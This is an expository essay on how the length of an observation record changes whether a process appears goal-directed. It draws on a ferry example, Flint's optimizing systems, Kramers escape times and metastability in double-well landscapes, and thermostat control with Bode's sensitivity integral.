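# How the timescale of observation affects whether a process counts as goal-directed

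## What it means to attribute a goal, and the four ways time enters

In the broadest sense, a process counts as goal-directed when it tends towards a particular outcome and keeps doing so after something pushes it off course. Biologists apply the idea to organisms and cells, engineers to controllers, and AI researchers to trained systems. Observers judge whether a process is goal-directed from a record of its behaviour, and the same process can look goal-directed in a short record and aimless in a long one, or the other way round.

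A ferry crosses a river in twenty minutes, waits ten minutes at the berth and comes back. Someone who watches one crossing sees it leave the west bank, drift downstream, turn its bow into the current and reach the east berth, and can reasonably conclude that it is making for the east bank. Someone who watches from six in the morning to six in the evening sees twelve crossings in each direction and has no reason to name either bank as the destination. The two observers may share the same definition of a goal, but they differ in their time window, the length of the record from which they attribute one.

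Attributing a goal to a process requires knowing more than where it ended up. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, take two marks of goal-directedness from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a trajectory after an outside disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find that trajectory from many different starting points. Their main case is a dung beetle carrying a ball of dung away from a pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle gets away wherever it starts, even if obstacles briefly turn it back towards the pile. Someone who filmed only the detour would see a beetle walking towards the pile. A record therefore has to be longer than the recovery to show persistence.

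Both marks concern what would have happened under other conditions, so a single run provides little evidence of either. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a car that travels once from one place to another. The trip is not evidence that the car drives itself until the car has managed it from arbitrary starting points and in varying traffic. Without some such test, one could attribute a goal to any process by describing whatever state it ended in as its goal. *Defining optimization*, a short statement of an open problem in the theory of agents, lists this among the difficulties that a good definition must resolve.

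### Feedback, directive correlation and the intentional stance

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. The paper stresses the mechanism of negative feedback, in which the remaining error between the object and its goal controls what the object does next and restrains movements that would overshoot the goal.

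"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not specify a time window in its definition, but the choice of window matters in two of its cases. The paper classes a snake's strike at a frog as behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for a signal to travel from the snake's eye to its muscles and correct the movement. Yet it also holds that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. These claims are consistent once the time window is explicit, because a record of the strike alone contains no signal from the frog, while a record that begins when the snake sights the frog contains the signal that aimed the strike. In the other case, a machine steers towards a moving light and overshoots. The overshoot produces a stronger stimulus, so the machine turns back harder, and its swings grow until it misses the light. The machine fails to reach its goal over the whole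 run, even though each turn is a correction towards it.

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The shell's flight time determined how far ahead the device had to predict, but the 1943 definition includes no corresponding quantity.

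Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines goal-directedness, which he called "directive correlation", in terms of three times. At t₀ something happens that affects both the organism and its surroundings. At t₁ the surroundings are in some state and the organism is doing something. At t₂ the goal condition holds. The behaviour is directively correlated with the surroundings if, had the event at t₀ gone differently within some range, the behaviour at t₁ would have varied to match the surroundings and the goal would still have come about at t₂.

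A cat chasing a mouse, which Rosenblueth and colleagues used as an example of prediction, fits the scheme. The mouse bolts left or right at t₀, its position and the cat's heading at t₁ both depend on that direction, and the cat catches it at t₂. A claim of this form is incomplete unless it specifies all three times, and an organism can satisfy it for one set of times but not another.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett moved the test from the process to the observer's understanding of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of studying a system: by its physical properties, by how its design makes it operate, or by the beliefs and desires that would account for what it does. The third, the intentional stance, is appropriate when it is the most useful way to understand the system.

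Whether it is useful to attribute a goal can depend on how long the observer watches. Samengo imagines a demon that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Someone who sees the gas but not the demon can predict the gas well by supposing that it "wants" to shrink into the left chamber. If the demon takes weekends off, that model becomes less accurate, and the observer needs a more elaborate one that distinguishes weekdays from weekends. An observer with records only from Monday to Friday would not notice the problem.

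### Flint's optimizing system

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, treats the agent and the thing it acts on as one physical system. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball rolling in a valley qualifies weakly. The system qualifies more strongly if it includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, because it can then cope with barriers too. A tree qualifies because it grows towards full size even after someone cuts it at the trunk. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where the balls come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

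A reviewer commenting below the essay notes that this is close to what mathematicians call an attractor, and that the clause about perturbations is redundant because the tendency must continue as long as the disturbance leaves the system inside the basin of attraction.

Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still ends at 1.41421. Near the answer the slope changes at a rate of 16, so each step removes about 16 × 0.001, or 1.6 per cent, of the remaining error. Roughly 85 per cent of a small displacement remains after ten steps, and less than 1 per cent after 300. The relaxation time, the typical time a system takes to settle after a small perturbation, is about 60 steps, so a ten-step record would barely show the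 program's tendency to return to the answer.

Flint sets no time limit on the approach to the target, so a program that needed three hundred million steps to recover would still qualify. But if any of these systems were sealed in a chamber for long enough, its power source would run down and its materials would degrade until only a uniform gas remained, so strictly speaking nothing tends towards its target set forever. Flint does not consider this a very serious problem, since engineers describe heating regulators without a caveat about the heat death of the universe. The essay still suggests two refinements, either assuming an external power source or calling something an optimizing system only "up to time T". A ferry that has just left the west bank is then an optimizing system for the east berth if T is half an hour, but not if T is a day.

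T seems to matter even when it is far shorter than the time to heat death. *Defining optimization* gives the example of ergodic systems, in which every trajectory eventually spreads over the whole range of states. Long-run optimization seems impossible in such systems, yet people regularly see what looks like optimization in physical systems whose laws are often ergodic. The paper concludes that optimization can be a "transient or temporary property of a trajectory".

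Flint denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, because a satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit. A scientist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, replied that drag and solar radiation pressure continuously slow a satellite, so it tends towards wreckage on the ground much as the ball tends towards the valley floor. She presented this as a change of target set, but it is at least as much a change of time window, because a satellite in low orbit hardly descends during a single orbit of about ninety minutes.

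Another commenter objected that the definition "inherently requires time". The commenter asked why a program should not count as an optimizer if it differentiates a function symbolically, solves for the point where the slope is zero, and outputs the optimum without passing through a series of better and better states. Flint asked why a dependence on time was an objection, and whether the complaint was only that nobody could tell from a single instant whether something is an optimizer. The commenter answered that an optimization problem, such as finding the largest value of a function, does not involve time, so it would be surprising if an account of solving one had to.

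That is a fair point against the definition as a general theory of optimization. It has less force when people attribute goals to things they watch, because their records always have some duration. But the verdict still depends on the length of time, which the definition doesn't specify. Another comment in the thread points to the same gap, noting that Flint never defined what it means to "evolve towards" a target. The definition needs either a time limit, if the system must reach the target, or a measure of distance, if it only has to get closer.

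### Four time parameters

Discussions of "short-term" and "long-term" goals tend to run together four quantities that can vary separately.

| Parameter | Meaning | In the ferry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | The length of the record from which an observer attributes a goal | One crossing, or a twelve-hour day |
| Sampling interval | The time between successive observations in that record | One reading a minute, or one an hour |
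| Goal horizon | How far ahead outcomes count towards the goal | Reaching the berth this half-hour, or keeping the service going for ten years |
| Adaptation time | How long the mechanism takes to change when its actions stop having their usual effects | Minutes for the crew to steer round a new sandbank, months for the operator to move the route |

The time window and the goal horizon are the easiest to confuse. The window is the period the observer's evidence covers, and the horizon is how far ahead the attributed goal lies. A morning spent watching a forester plant oaks can support attributing a goal fifty years off, while a year's record of someone swatting flies may not support attributing any goal more than a few seconds off.

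Adaptation time is a property of the mechanism and doesn't depend on the observer. It matters for stricter notions of agency, including the idea that an agent is something that would adapt if the consequences of its actions changed. The review of Flint's essay similarly defines agency as optimization plus learning, the ability to steer a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one the agent is in. An observer who watches for less than the adaptation time will see a fixed mechanism, even if it might have learned later.

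Changing only the sampling interval can reverse the verdict on whether a process is goal-directed. Suppose the ferry lies at the west berth from the hour until ten past, reaches the east berth at half past, and is back on the hour. Two observers watch it for the same twelve hours and consider the same candidate goals. One notes its position at five past every hour, gets twelve identical readings, and concludes that the ferry is moored. The other notes its position every minute and gets 720 readings, which show repeated runs to a berth with corrections for the current.

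### Whether a time window fits into an agent's reference frame

Abel and colleagues give the most general recent argument that such attributions depend on the observer's choices. They start from four conditions on agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can decide whether a system meets each condition only by making a commitment that the system itself does not determine. These four commitments make up a reference frame.

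A system's boundary can be drawn in several places. In Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, the stick may or may not count as part of the person. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables are included in the causal model. Attributing a goal requires a principle for separating meaningful goal pursuit from trivial cases, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can appear to have that temperature as its goal, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. A policy, the rule that maps an AI system's observations to its actions, is adaptive in the sense that it responds to inputs, but it can also be considered fixed because it always gives the same response to the same input.

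Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and do not formally define a frame. They call the choice of commitments arbitrary, but their examples show only that verdicts vary with the choice. They leave open whether some choices are better than others, and proposals for a preferred timescale depend on the answer.

The four commitments do not include a time window, and it is not obvious which of them should cover it. The boundary could include it only if observers drew boundaries in time as well as space. The two people watching the ferry would then be talking about different objects, a twenty-minute ferry and a twelve-hour ferry, and would no longer seem to disagree about one boat. The sampling interval fits naturally into the choice of causal variables, since "position at five past each hour" and "position each minute" are different variables. The adaptation time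 is relevant to the fourth commitment, which determines what changes in behaviour count.

It seems cleaner to state the window once, as a fifth commitment that applies to the whole frame. Of the existing four, it fits best under the principle for meaningful goal pursuit. If that principle is usefulness in prediction, as Dennett's stance suggests, the predictions have to cover some period, and the demon's weekends show that the answer changes with the period. But the window also limits what an observer can find out about adaptation, and agency on this account requires all the conditions together. An observer who judged the goal from a year of behaviour and adaptivity from an afternoon would be combining findings from two different records.

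### What a longer window does to an attributed goal

Sometimes a goal that can be attributed to a system over a short period disappears over a longer one. Flint describes a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the crew puts them back the next day, so a record of several months supports attributing to the system the goal of a house that matches the blueprint. In a record that continues after the food and power run out, walls that fall stay down and the system no longer tends towards a house.

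In other cases a different goal replaces the old one. Over a day the ferry favours neither bank, but it may well keep to a timetable. If fog delays it by ten minutes and it makes up the time by shortening its stops, then keeping to the timetable passes the test of persistence that reaching the east berth failed. A candidate goal has to pass such a test because otherwise an observer could name whatever the process did next as its new goal, and no goal would ever disappear without being replaced.

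Behaviour can also undermine itself by serving a goal over a short period but destroying the means to it over a longer one. The scientist who gave the satellite example also described a predator so much better than its prey that it eats them all and then dies out. If a stock of 1,000 prey animals gains 100 a year and the predators take 120, the hunting looks successful in any single year, but the stock falls by 20 a year and is gone in fifty years.

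Self-undermining and the plain disappearance of a goal have different causes. The sealed chamber would decay whether or not the crew built anything, but the prey would have lasted if the predators had taken 100 a year. An observer with a longer record may see only that the success stopped. To tell the two apart, the observer also needs to know what would have happened if the behaviour had been different.

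## A particle that moves between two resting states

A ball that has rolled to the bottom of Flint's valley stays there, but a glass bead a thousandth of a millimetre across, suspended in water, never settles permanently, because water molecules strike it from all sides and occasionally push it a long way uphill. If the bead's landscape has two valleys, or wells, one shallow and one deep, with a ridge between them, physicists can calculate how long it stays in each. We can use these times to calculate how the target set changes with the time window, without having to call the bead an agent.

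### Kramers' escape time

Kramers (1940), in *Brownian Motion in a Field of Force and the Diffusion Model*, modeled a chemical reaction as a particle escaping from one well over a ridge into a deeper one, and calculated how often it escapes. The natural unit for the ridge's height is the thermal energy, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which sets the typical size of the energy fluctuations that heat produces.

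Kramers assumed a ridge many thermal units high. A particle then has ample time to explore the bottom of its well before it escapes, and the chance of finding it at a given height falls exponentially with that height. At the top of a ridge of 10 thermal units the chance is lower than at the bottom by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Kramers then worked out the trickle of particles over the top and divided it by the number still in the well, which gives the chance of escape per unit of time. The inverse of that chance is the mean escape time:

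mean escape time ≈ t₀ · exp(barrier height / thermal energy)

*Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics (Berglund, 2011), describes a proof that shows where the exponential comes from. The proof divides time into equal intervals and treats each one as an "attempt" to leave the well. If one attempt in 22,026 succeeds, the particle escapes after 22,026 attempts on average. With t₀ set at 1 second, a barrier of 10 thermal units therefore holds the particle for about 6 hours. Raising the barrier to 15 units makes the wait 148 times as long, or about 38 days.

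These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. When the barrier is high, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. About 15 per cent of particles leave the 10-unit well within the first hour, and about 5 per cent are still there after 18 hours. Because the distribution is memoryless, a particle that has been in the well for five hours has the same average wait ahead of it as one that arrived a minute ago, and a long stay doesn't indicate that it will escape soon.

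The time t₀ depends on friction and on the curvature of the landscape at the bottom of the well and the top of the ridge. Kramers predicted that escape would be fastest at intermediate friction, because heavy friction slows the passage over the ridge, while with very light friction the particle rarely gains enough energy from its surroundings to reach the top. Rondin and colleagues (2017), in *Direct Measurement of Kramers' Turnover with a Levitated Nanoparticle*, confirmed this by holding a silica particle with a radius of 68 nanometres in a double well of laser light and varying the gas pressure around it. Changing the friction lengthens or shortens every escape time in the landscape, but it doesn't change the long-run share of time the particle spends in each well.

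The exponential part also has direct experimental support. According to *Optical Tweezers* (2020), a tutorial on trapping small objects with light, Simon and colleagues, and later McCann and colleagues, were the first to watch single particles escape from a well in this way. In *Universality in escape from a modulated potential well*, a camera took 200 frames a second of a small sphere in water as it moved between two laser traps. The experimenters measured the shape of the landscape and used it in Kramers' formula to calculate escape rates, which matched the observed rates over four orders of magnitude. A change of about nine thermal units in the barrier would produce a range that wide.

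### Minutes, days and years

In this example, the ridge is 10 thermal units above the shallow well and 15 above the deep one, and the ridge and the bottoms of both wells have the same curvature. A particle in either well therefore recovers from a small push in about 0.16 seconds (t₀/2π).

An observer who watches for ten minutes, starting with the particle in the shallow well, will almost certainly see it stay there, because the chance of an escape in that time is under 3 per cent. If the observer pushes the particle a little way up either side, it returns within a second. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, the bottom of the shallow well is its target set. A second observer, whose particle starts in the deep well, has equal reason to say the same of the deep well.

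Over two days, both observers will probably name the deep well as the particle's goal, because a particle that starts in the shallow well has a 99.3 per cent chance of being in the deep one by then. If someone carries it back over the ridge, it returns within hours, so over two days it can recover from a much larger perturbation than any it could recover from in ten minutes. The shallow well passed every test in the short record, but in the longer record it is a place where the particle was delayed on its way to the deep one.

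A record of several years shows the particle making nearly ten round trips a year, each with about 38 days in the deep well and 6 hours in the shallow one. Unlike the ferry, it divides its time very unequally, spending about 148 times as long in the deep well as in the shallow one.

That ratio holds only for wells of equal width. In *Mesoscopic Biochemical Basis of Isogenetic Inheritance and Canalization* (2012), which applies Kramers' theory to the states of living cells, the ratio of the two escape rates also depends on the square root of the ratio of the curvatures, so a wide well holds a particle longer than a narrow one of the same depth. If the shallow well were twice as wide, the ratio would drop to 74, and if it were more than 148 times as wide, the particle would spend most of its time there. In the long run, the particle spends more time in the well with the lower free energy, which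 depends on both depth and width.

The verdict at the middle timescale also depends on the difference in depth between the wells. If both were 10 units deep, the particle would still stay where it started in a ten-minute record, but it would cross between the wells about eight times in a two-day record. No observation window would show one well as the destination from both starting points.

### Metastability

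Physicists call a state metastable if a system stays in it long enough for it to look final but eventually leaves. Metastability explains the puzzle about ergodic systems in *Defining optimization*. The particle visits its whole landscape if it has enough time, but for hours or weeks it behaves as if only one well existed. In *Broken ergodicity*, Palmer (1982) advised physicists who study materials that behave this way to average over one region of the landscape at a time, because the system does not reach the others during an experiment.

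*Nonlinear Stochastic Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and Quasi-linear Parabolic PDE's* (Freidlin and Koralov, 2009) defines the metastable state for a given starting point and timescale. It is the resting state near which the process spends most of that time, with a probability that approaches one as the noise weakens. For the particle that starts in the shallow well, the metastable state is the shallow well on a timescale of minutes and the deep well on a timescale of days.

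On a timescale of years, the particle's goal is still the deep well, because the definition depends only on where the particle spends most of its time. An observer who requires the particle to stay in its target set would have to include both wells in that set, since the particle keeps leaving each of them. The observer could not attribute these departures to outside perturbations, because the heat that causes them is part of the system. So over the longest observation windows, the verdict also depends on what counts as reaching a goal.

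Freidlin had developed the general theory, now called Freidlin–Wentzell theory, with Alexander Wentzell from about 1970. It assigns every path a number, called its action, which grows with how far the path departs from where the forces alone would carry the particle. The probability of a path falls exponentially with its action divided by the strength of the noise, so when the noise is weak, nearly all escapes follow the path with the smallest action. In an energy landscape, that path crosses the lowest ridge, and the theory reproduces the exponential in Kramers' formula. The theory also covers systems that have no energy landscape, although it does not supply t₀ for them.

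Weak noise matters because it increases the ratio between the two escape times. Halving the temperature doubles both barriers, measured in thermal units, to 20 and 30. If t₀ stays at 1 second, the particle leaves the shallow well after about 15 years and the deep one after about 340,000 years, so the ratio rises from 148 to 22,026.

With more than two wells, the apparently final states form a hierarchy. Suppose there are three wells in a row, separated by two ridges. The left ridge is 15 thermal units above the left well and 12 above the middle well. The right ridge is 8 units above the middle well and 20 above the right well. With t₀ at 1 second, a particle typically leaves the middle well after about 50 minutes, the left well after 38 days and the right well after 15 years.

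| Time window | Starting on the left | Starting in the middle | Starting on the right | Apparently final states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Left | Middle | Right | Three |
| One day | Left | Right, in 98 cases out of 100 | Right | Two |
| One year | Right | Right | Right | One |

*Metastability and time scales for parabolic equations with drift 2* (Landim, Lee and Seo, 2024) proves that this pattern holds for a broad class of noisy systems with finitely many wells. As the noise weakens, a sequence of critical timescales appears, each vastly longer than the one before. The expected outcome from a given starting well is constant between neighbouring critical timescales and changes gradually from one constant value to the next at each critical timescale. The paper arranges the wells in a tree with one generation for each critical timescale, and a well such as the middle one drops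 out once the particle spends only a negligible share of its time there.

*Metastability and time scales for parabolic equations with drift 1* (2023) explains that Freidlin and Wentzell had described the behaviour between the critical timescales but not at them. At those timescales, a single record can be misleading. In the two-well landscape, where one critical timescale is about 6 hours, 37 per cent of particles that start in the shallow well are still there after one mean escape time. Observers who each watch one identical particle for that long will disagree about where it was going, even though they use the same definition and observation window.

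In the table's middle row, two particles in a hundred cross the higher ridge into the left well and stay there for more than a month. They raise the average time to get from the middle to the right well to about 17 hours, although nearly all particles take about 50 minutes. Berglund uses a three-well landscape to make this point about averages. The mean arrival time can therefore be a poor guide for choosing a time window, because hardly any particle takes about that long.

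### A target that moves

*Stochastic Resonance in Two-State Markov Chains* (Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, 2000) describes a version in which the two wells periodically exchange depths. The idea came from attempts to explain the ice ages. The sun's warming of the Earth varies by about 0.1 per cent over 100,000 years, too little to push the climate from a cold state to one about 10 degrees warmer. Random fluctuations could supply the rest of the push, while the small variation determined which state was more stable at any time.

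If the wells in the 10-and-15 landscape exchange depths every ten minutes, the particle usually stays where it is throughout the cycle. If they exchange depths every five days, the particle moves to the deeper well about 6 hours after each exchange, and so spends about 95 per cent of its time in whichever well is currently deeper. To someone who watched for a month, it would seem to pursue a moving target. The two cases differ only in whether the particle has time to escape from the shallow well before the next exchange.

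### The gap between fast and slow relaxation times

The particle has two relaxation times. It settles within a well in 0.16 seconds, while the distribution of many such particles between the wells takes about 6 hours to settle. *Nonlinear response theory for Markov processes IV* (2022) obtains the slower relaxation rate by adding the crossing rates in the two directions. The rate out of the shallow well is so much higher that it makes up almost the whole sum.

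Because these times are far apart, the observer can attribute the same target set using almost any window between 2 seconds and 40 minutes, a more than thousandfold range. A 2-second window is more than ten times the fast relaxation time, so it is long enough to show the particle returning to the bottom. A 40-minute window is short enough that about nine particles in ten have not left the shallow well.

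Attributing a goal to the particle is less secure for the deep well. About 95 per cent of particles have left the shallow well by 18 hours, and about 10 per cent of those in the deep well have left it by 4 days, so the attribution holds over only about a fivefold range of timescales. At half the temperature, the range would run from about 46 years to about 36,000 years, a factor of nearly 800. The same landscape can therefore support a firm attribution on one timescale and a less secure one on another, and cooling makes the second firmer.

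A group of particles reaches its long-run proportions much sooner than a single particle's record does, so the 38-day wait in the deep well isn't a third relaxation time. If a thousand particles start in the shallow well, they reach their long-run split within a day or two, with all but about seven in the deep well. A single particle's record takes many months to show the same proportions, because the particle must first make several round trips between the wells. Someone attributing a goal usually has only one record, so the longer time applies.

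The gap can be missing because the barrier is low. If the barrier is only about one thermal unit high, the particle crosses before it has settled, and Kramers' assumption fails. Any observation window long enough to be informative then shows the particle wandering over both wells. A completely flat landscape has no characteristic time, and *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) notes that the mean time a freely diffusing particle takes to first reach a given point is infinite.

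A landscape can also have high barriers and no gap, if the barriers come in many slightly different heights. Barriers whose heights differ by half a thermal unit give escape times that differ by a factor of only 1.65, so each time the window gets modestly longer, the particle can escape from another set of wells. Scher, Shlesinger and Bendler (1991), in *Time-Scale Invariance in Transport and Relaxation*, attribute many puzzling properties of disordered materials to waiting times with long tails, in which very long waits are far more common than in an exponential distribution. If the tail is long enough, the mean wait is infinite. In such a material, each well can look like a resting place for a while, but the set of apparent targets keeps changing as the window lengthens.

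## A thermostat

We can read a thermostat's target from its dial instead of having to infer it. We can then compare that target with what observers would conclude from records of the thermostat's behaviour of different lengths.

A room's thermostat is set to 20°C. The heater comes on when the temperature falls to 19.5°C and goes off when it reaches 20.5°C. If the heater stayed off, the room would eventually cool to the outdoor temperature of 5°C. If the heater stayed on, the room would eventually warm to 35°C. The room's time constant is 5 hours, so in that time its temperature would move about 63 per cent of the way to either limit.

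The heater comes on when the room is 15.5 degrees below 35°C and goes off when it is 14.5 degrees below, so heating takes 5 × ln(15.5/14.5) hours, or 20 minutes. Cooling also takes 20 minutes, because the room goes from 15.5 to 14.5 degrees above 5°C. The thermostat goes through 36 of these 40-minute cycles a day.

### Three records of the same room

In half of all ten-minute records, the heater doesn't switch on or off. A record that starts as the heater comes on shows the temperature rising from 19.5 to 20.0°C, but nothing in it identifies 20°C as the target. An observer with a very precise thermometer could fit a curve to the readings and conclude that the room was warming toward 35°C. Someone who watched just after the heater went off would conclude that it was cooling toward 5°C. Both would be right about where the temperature would settle if the heater stayed as it was, but neither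 would have found the thermostat's target.

Disturbing the room doesn't help much in so short a record. If someone opens a window until the room is at 18°C and then closes it, the temperature is only about 18.6°C ten minutes later and takes 38 minutes to reach 20°C. A heater left on without a thermostat would warm the room in the same way.

A one-day record shows the temperature repeatedly turning back at the same two values. Even this has another possible explanation. A heater jammed at half power would also keep the room at 20°C when it is 5°C outdoors, and the room would return to 20°C after being aired. This is a physical version of the broken thermostat in Abel and colleagues' example. The two rooms behave differently once the weather changes. If the outdoor temperature falls to 0°C, the room with the jammed heater drifts down to 15°C, while the thermostat keeps its room between 19.5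 and 20.5°C by switching the heater on for 30 minutes and off for 15. The room with the jammed heater cools by less than 0.2 degrees in the first ten minutes, but by more than 3 degrees in five hours.

Observing the thermostat through a day of ordinary weather changes is therefore enough to attribute to it the goal of keeping the room near 20°C, within limits. This heater can make the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so when it is colder than about −10°C outside, the heater runs continuously and the room stays below 20°C. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter whose first example is a household furnace, gives the design rule that the furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day.

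The observer also has to know what to look for in the record. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes a puzzle called "Friedman's thermostat", after Friedman's analogy between a thermostat and a central bank controlling the money supply. If a thermostat works well, the indoor temperature shows no correlation with either the outdoor temperature or the furnace, although both affect it. The furnace and the outdoor temperature are strongly correlated with each other.

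In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller for 1,000 seconds. The controller settled in about a hundredth of a second, and the disturbance varied over about a second. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance but only 0.002 with the variable it controlled. Searching the record for whatever moved with the controlled variable would therefore turn up nothing. The evidence of a goal is that the variable stays still when it would otherwise have moved, so the observer needs some idea of what the room would do without the thermostat.

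Sampling too slowly can remove the evidence altogether. Kennaway also considers a randomly varying voltage across a capacitor, where the voltage completely determines the current. If the interval between readings is longer than the time over which the voltage stays correlated with itself, the voltage and current readings look like unrelated noise, and taking more at that interval does not reveal the connection.

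In a 20-year record, the dial setting changes. In Pearson's example, the thermostat is set to 55°F until six in the morning and 65°F afterwards, and newer models adjust the setting automatically, using learned patterns of when people are likely to be at home. If the household in our example turns the dial down to 16°C at night, the heater stays off for one and a half to two hours while the room cools. An observer who cannot see the dial might take this for a breakdown. Over 20 years, no single temperature fits as the target, but an observer who also has a record of the dial can see that the room tends to follow it and can treat matching the dial as the goal.

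The equipment probably won't last 20 years either. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) puts the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, and 20 years is about 175,000 hours. A household thermostat is much simpler than the aircraft electronics Stein worked on and may well fail less often, but a 20-year record without a failed heater or a replaced thermostat would be unusual.

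Some of the wear comes from the switching that keeps the room near its set temperature. IEEE's *Bang-bang Control*, a reference page on controllers that switch between full power and none, explains that designers leave a gap between the two switching temperatures because rapid switching wears out mechanical relays. Suppose an owner narrows the gap to a tenth of its width, so that the heater switches at 19.95 and 20.05°C. Each phase then lasts 2 minutes, and the thermostat goes through 360 cycles a day instead of 36. If the heater is in use all year and the relay is good for 100,000 cycles, the relay lasts about seven and a half years with the wide gap and nine months with the narrow one. The narrow gap gives better control in any one-day record, but over a few years it undermines that control by wearing out the relay.

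A thermostat can be described as having a goal without being called an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the thermostat's set point as a minimal mandate but denies it agency because it only compares the temperature with that set point and does not assess what matters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a thermostat as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

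### A smoothly regulated room

An on-off thermostat is awkward to analyse mathematically because it responds in jumps. Engineers have a more complete theory for controllers that adjust the heat smoothly, and it shows which disturbances a regulator can resist.

A lighter room has a time constant of 1 hour and an integral controller, which keeps changing the heating power as long as there is an error. Every hour, for each degree the room is too cold, the controller adds enough power to warm the room by one degree in the long run. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) explains why such a controller leaves no lasting error. If the room settled at the wrong temperature, the controller would keep changing the power, so the room would not have settled.

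Suppose the outdoor temperature drops by 10 degrees and stays there. After an hour, the regulated room is 5.3 degrees colder, and with constant heating it would be 6.3 degrees colder, so the controller has made little difference. After 12 hours, the regulated room is back within a tenth of a degree of its target, while with constant heating it would be 10 degrees colder.

The weather also fluctuates, and the controller's effect then depends on how quickly it does so. The sensitivity function, S, is the ratio of a disturbance's effect on the room with the controller to its effect without it. A value of 0.1 means the controller removes nine-tenths of the effect, and a value above 1 means it makes the effect larger.

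To calculate S, engineers describe everything that happens to an error on its way round the loop of controller and room by a single expression, L. Here L = 1/(s(s+1)), with time in hours. The factor 1/s stands for the controller, which accumulates the error, and 1/(s+1) stands for the room's delayed response to heat. The sensitivity function is S = 1/(1+L). For a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, s becomes iω, where ω is 2π divided by the period in hours, and the size of S is

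|S| = ω · √(1 + ω²) / √(1 − ω² + ω⁴)

The table applies this to an outdoor temperature that varies by 10 degrees from top to bottom.

| Period of the outdoor swing | Indoor swing with constant heating | Indoor swing with the controller | Size of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 hours | 10.0°C | 1.0°C | 0.10 |
| 24 hours | 9.7°C | 2.7°C | 0.28 |
| 8.9 hours | 8.2°C | 8.2°C | 1.00 |
| 6.3 hours | 7.1°C | 10.0°C | 1.41 |
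| 38 minutes | 1.0°C | 1.0°C | 1.01 |

The controller greatly reduces slow swings and has no net effect at a period of about 8.9 hours. It amplifies faster swings, by up to about 47 per cent at a period of 5.4 hours. In the last row, where the outdoor temperature swings every 38 minutes, the regulated room's temperature hardly changes because the room responds too slowly to follow such fast swings, with or without the controller.

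The heater amplifies the swing because its correction comes late. With a 63-hour swing, the heater's effect on the room is opposite to the weather's and almost exactly as large, and it lags by only about an hour, so the two nearly cancel. With a 6.3-hour swing, the two effects are again equal in size, but the correction lags by about an hour and a half, a quarter of the cycle. Two equal swings a quarter of a cycle apart add up to a swing √2 times as large as either, which accounts for the 41 per cent increase.

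### Bode's integral

Making the same controller four times as strong helps with slow disturbances but worsens the amplification of fast ones. A 63-hour swing shrinks to 2.5 per cent instead of 10, and the 6.3-hour swing, which the weaker controller amplified, now shrinks to 45 per cent. But swings with a period of about 3 hours more than double. The period at which the controller switches from reducing swings to amplifying them has moved from 8.9 hours to 4.4.

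Hendrik Bode, who studied feedback in amplifiers, found the general rule behind this trade-off. For a large class of regulators,

∫ ln|S| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the negative and positive areas must cancel. Reducing disturbances to a tenth over one range of frequencies balances amplifying them tenfold over an equally wide range. In the room with the original controller, the area is about −0.85 for periods longer than 8.9 hours and +0.85 for shorter ones.

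*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions. The system must be linear, its properties must not change over time, and it must be stable with the controller running. L must have no unstable part, meaning nothing that would grow without limit on its own. L must also fall off quickly enough at high frequencies, which for an expression like ours means having at least two more poles than zeros. A pole is a value of s at which L becomes infinite, and a zero is one at which L vanishes. Our L has poles at 0 and −1 and no zeros, so it qualifies. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive a similar constraint for controllers that work in discrete time steps, as a digital thermostat does.

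They also give a more general formula that we can use as a check. For a loop without unstable parts, the integral equals the sum of the poles with the controller running, minus the sum of the poles of L, all multiplied by π/2. With the controller running, the poles of our room are the solutions of s² + s + 1 = 0, which add up to −1. The poles of L also add up to −1, so the integral is zero.

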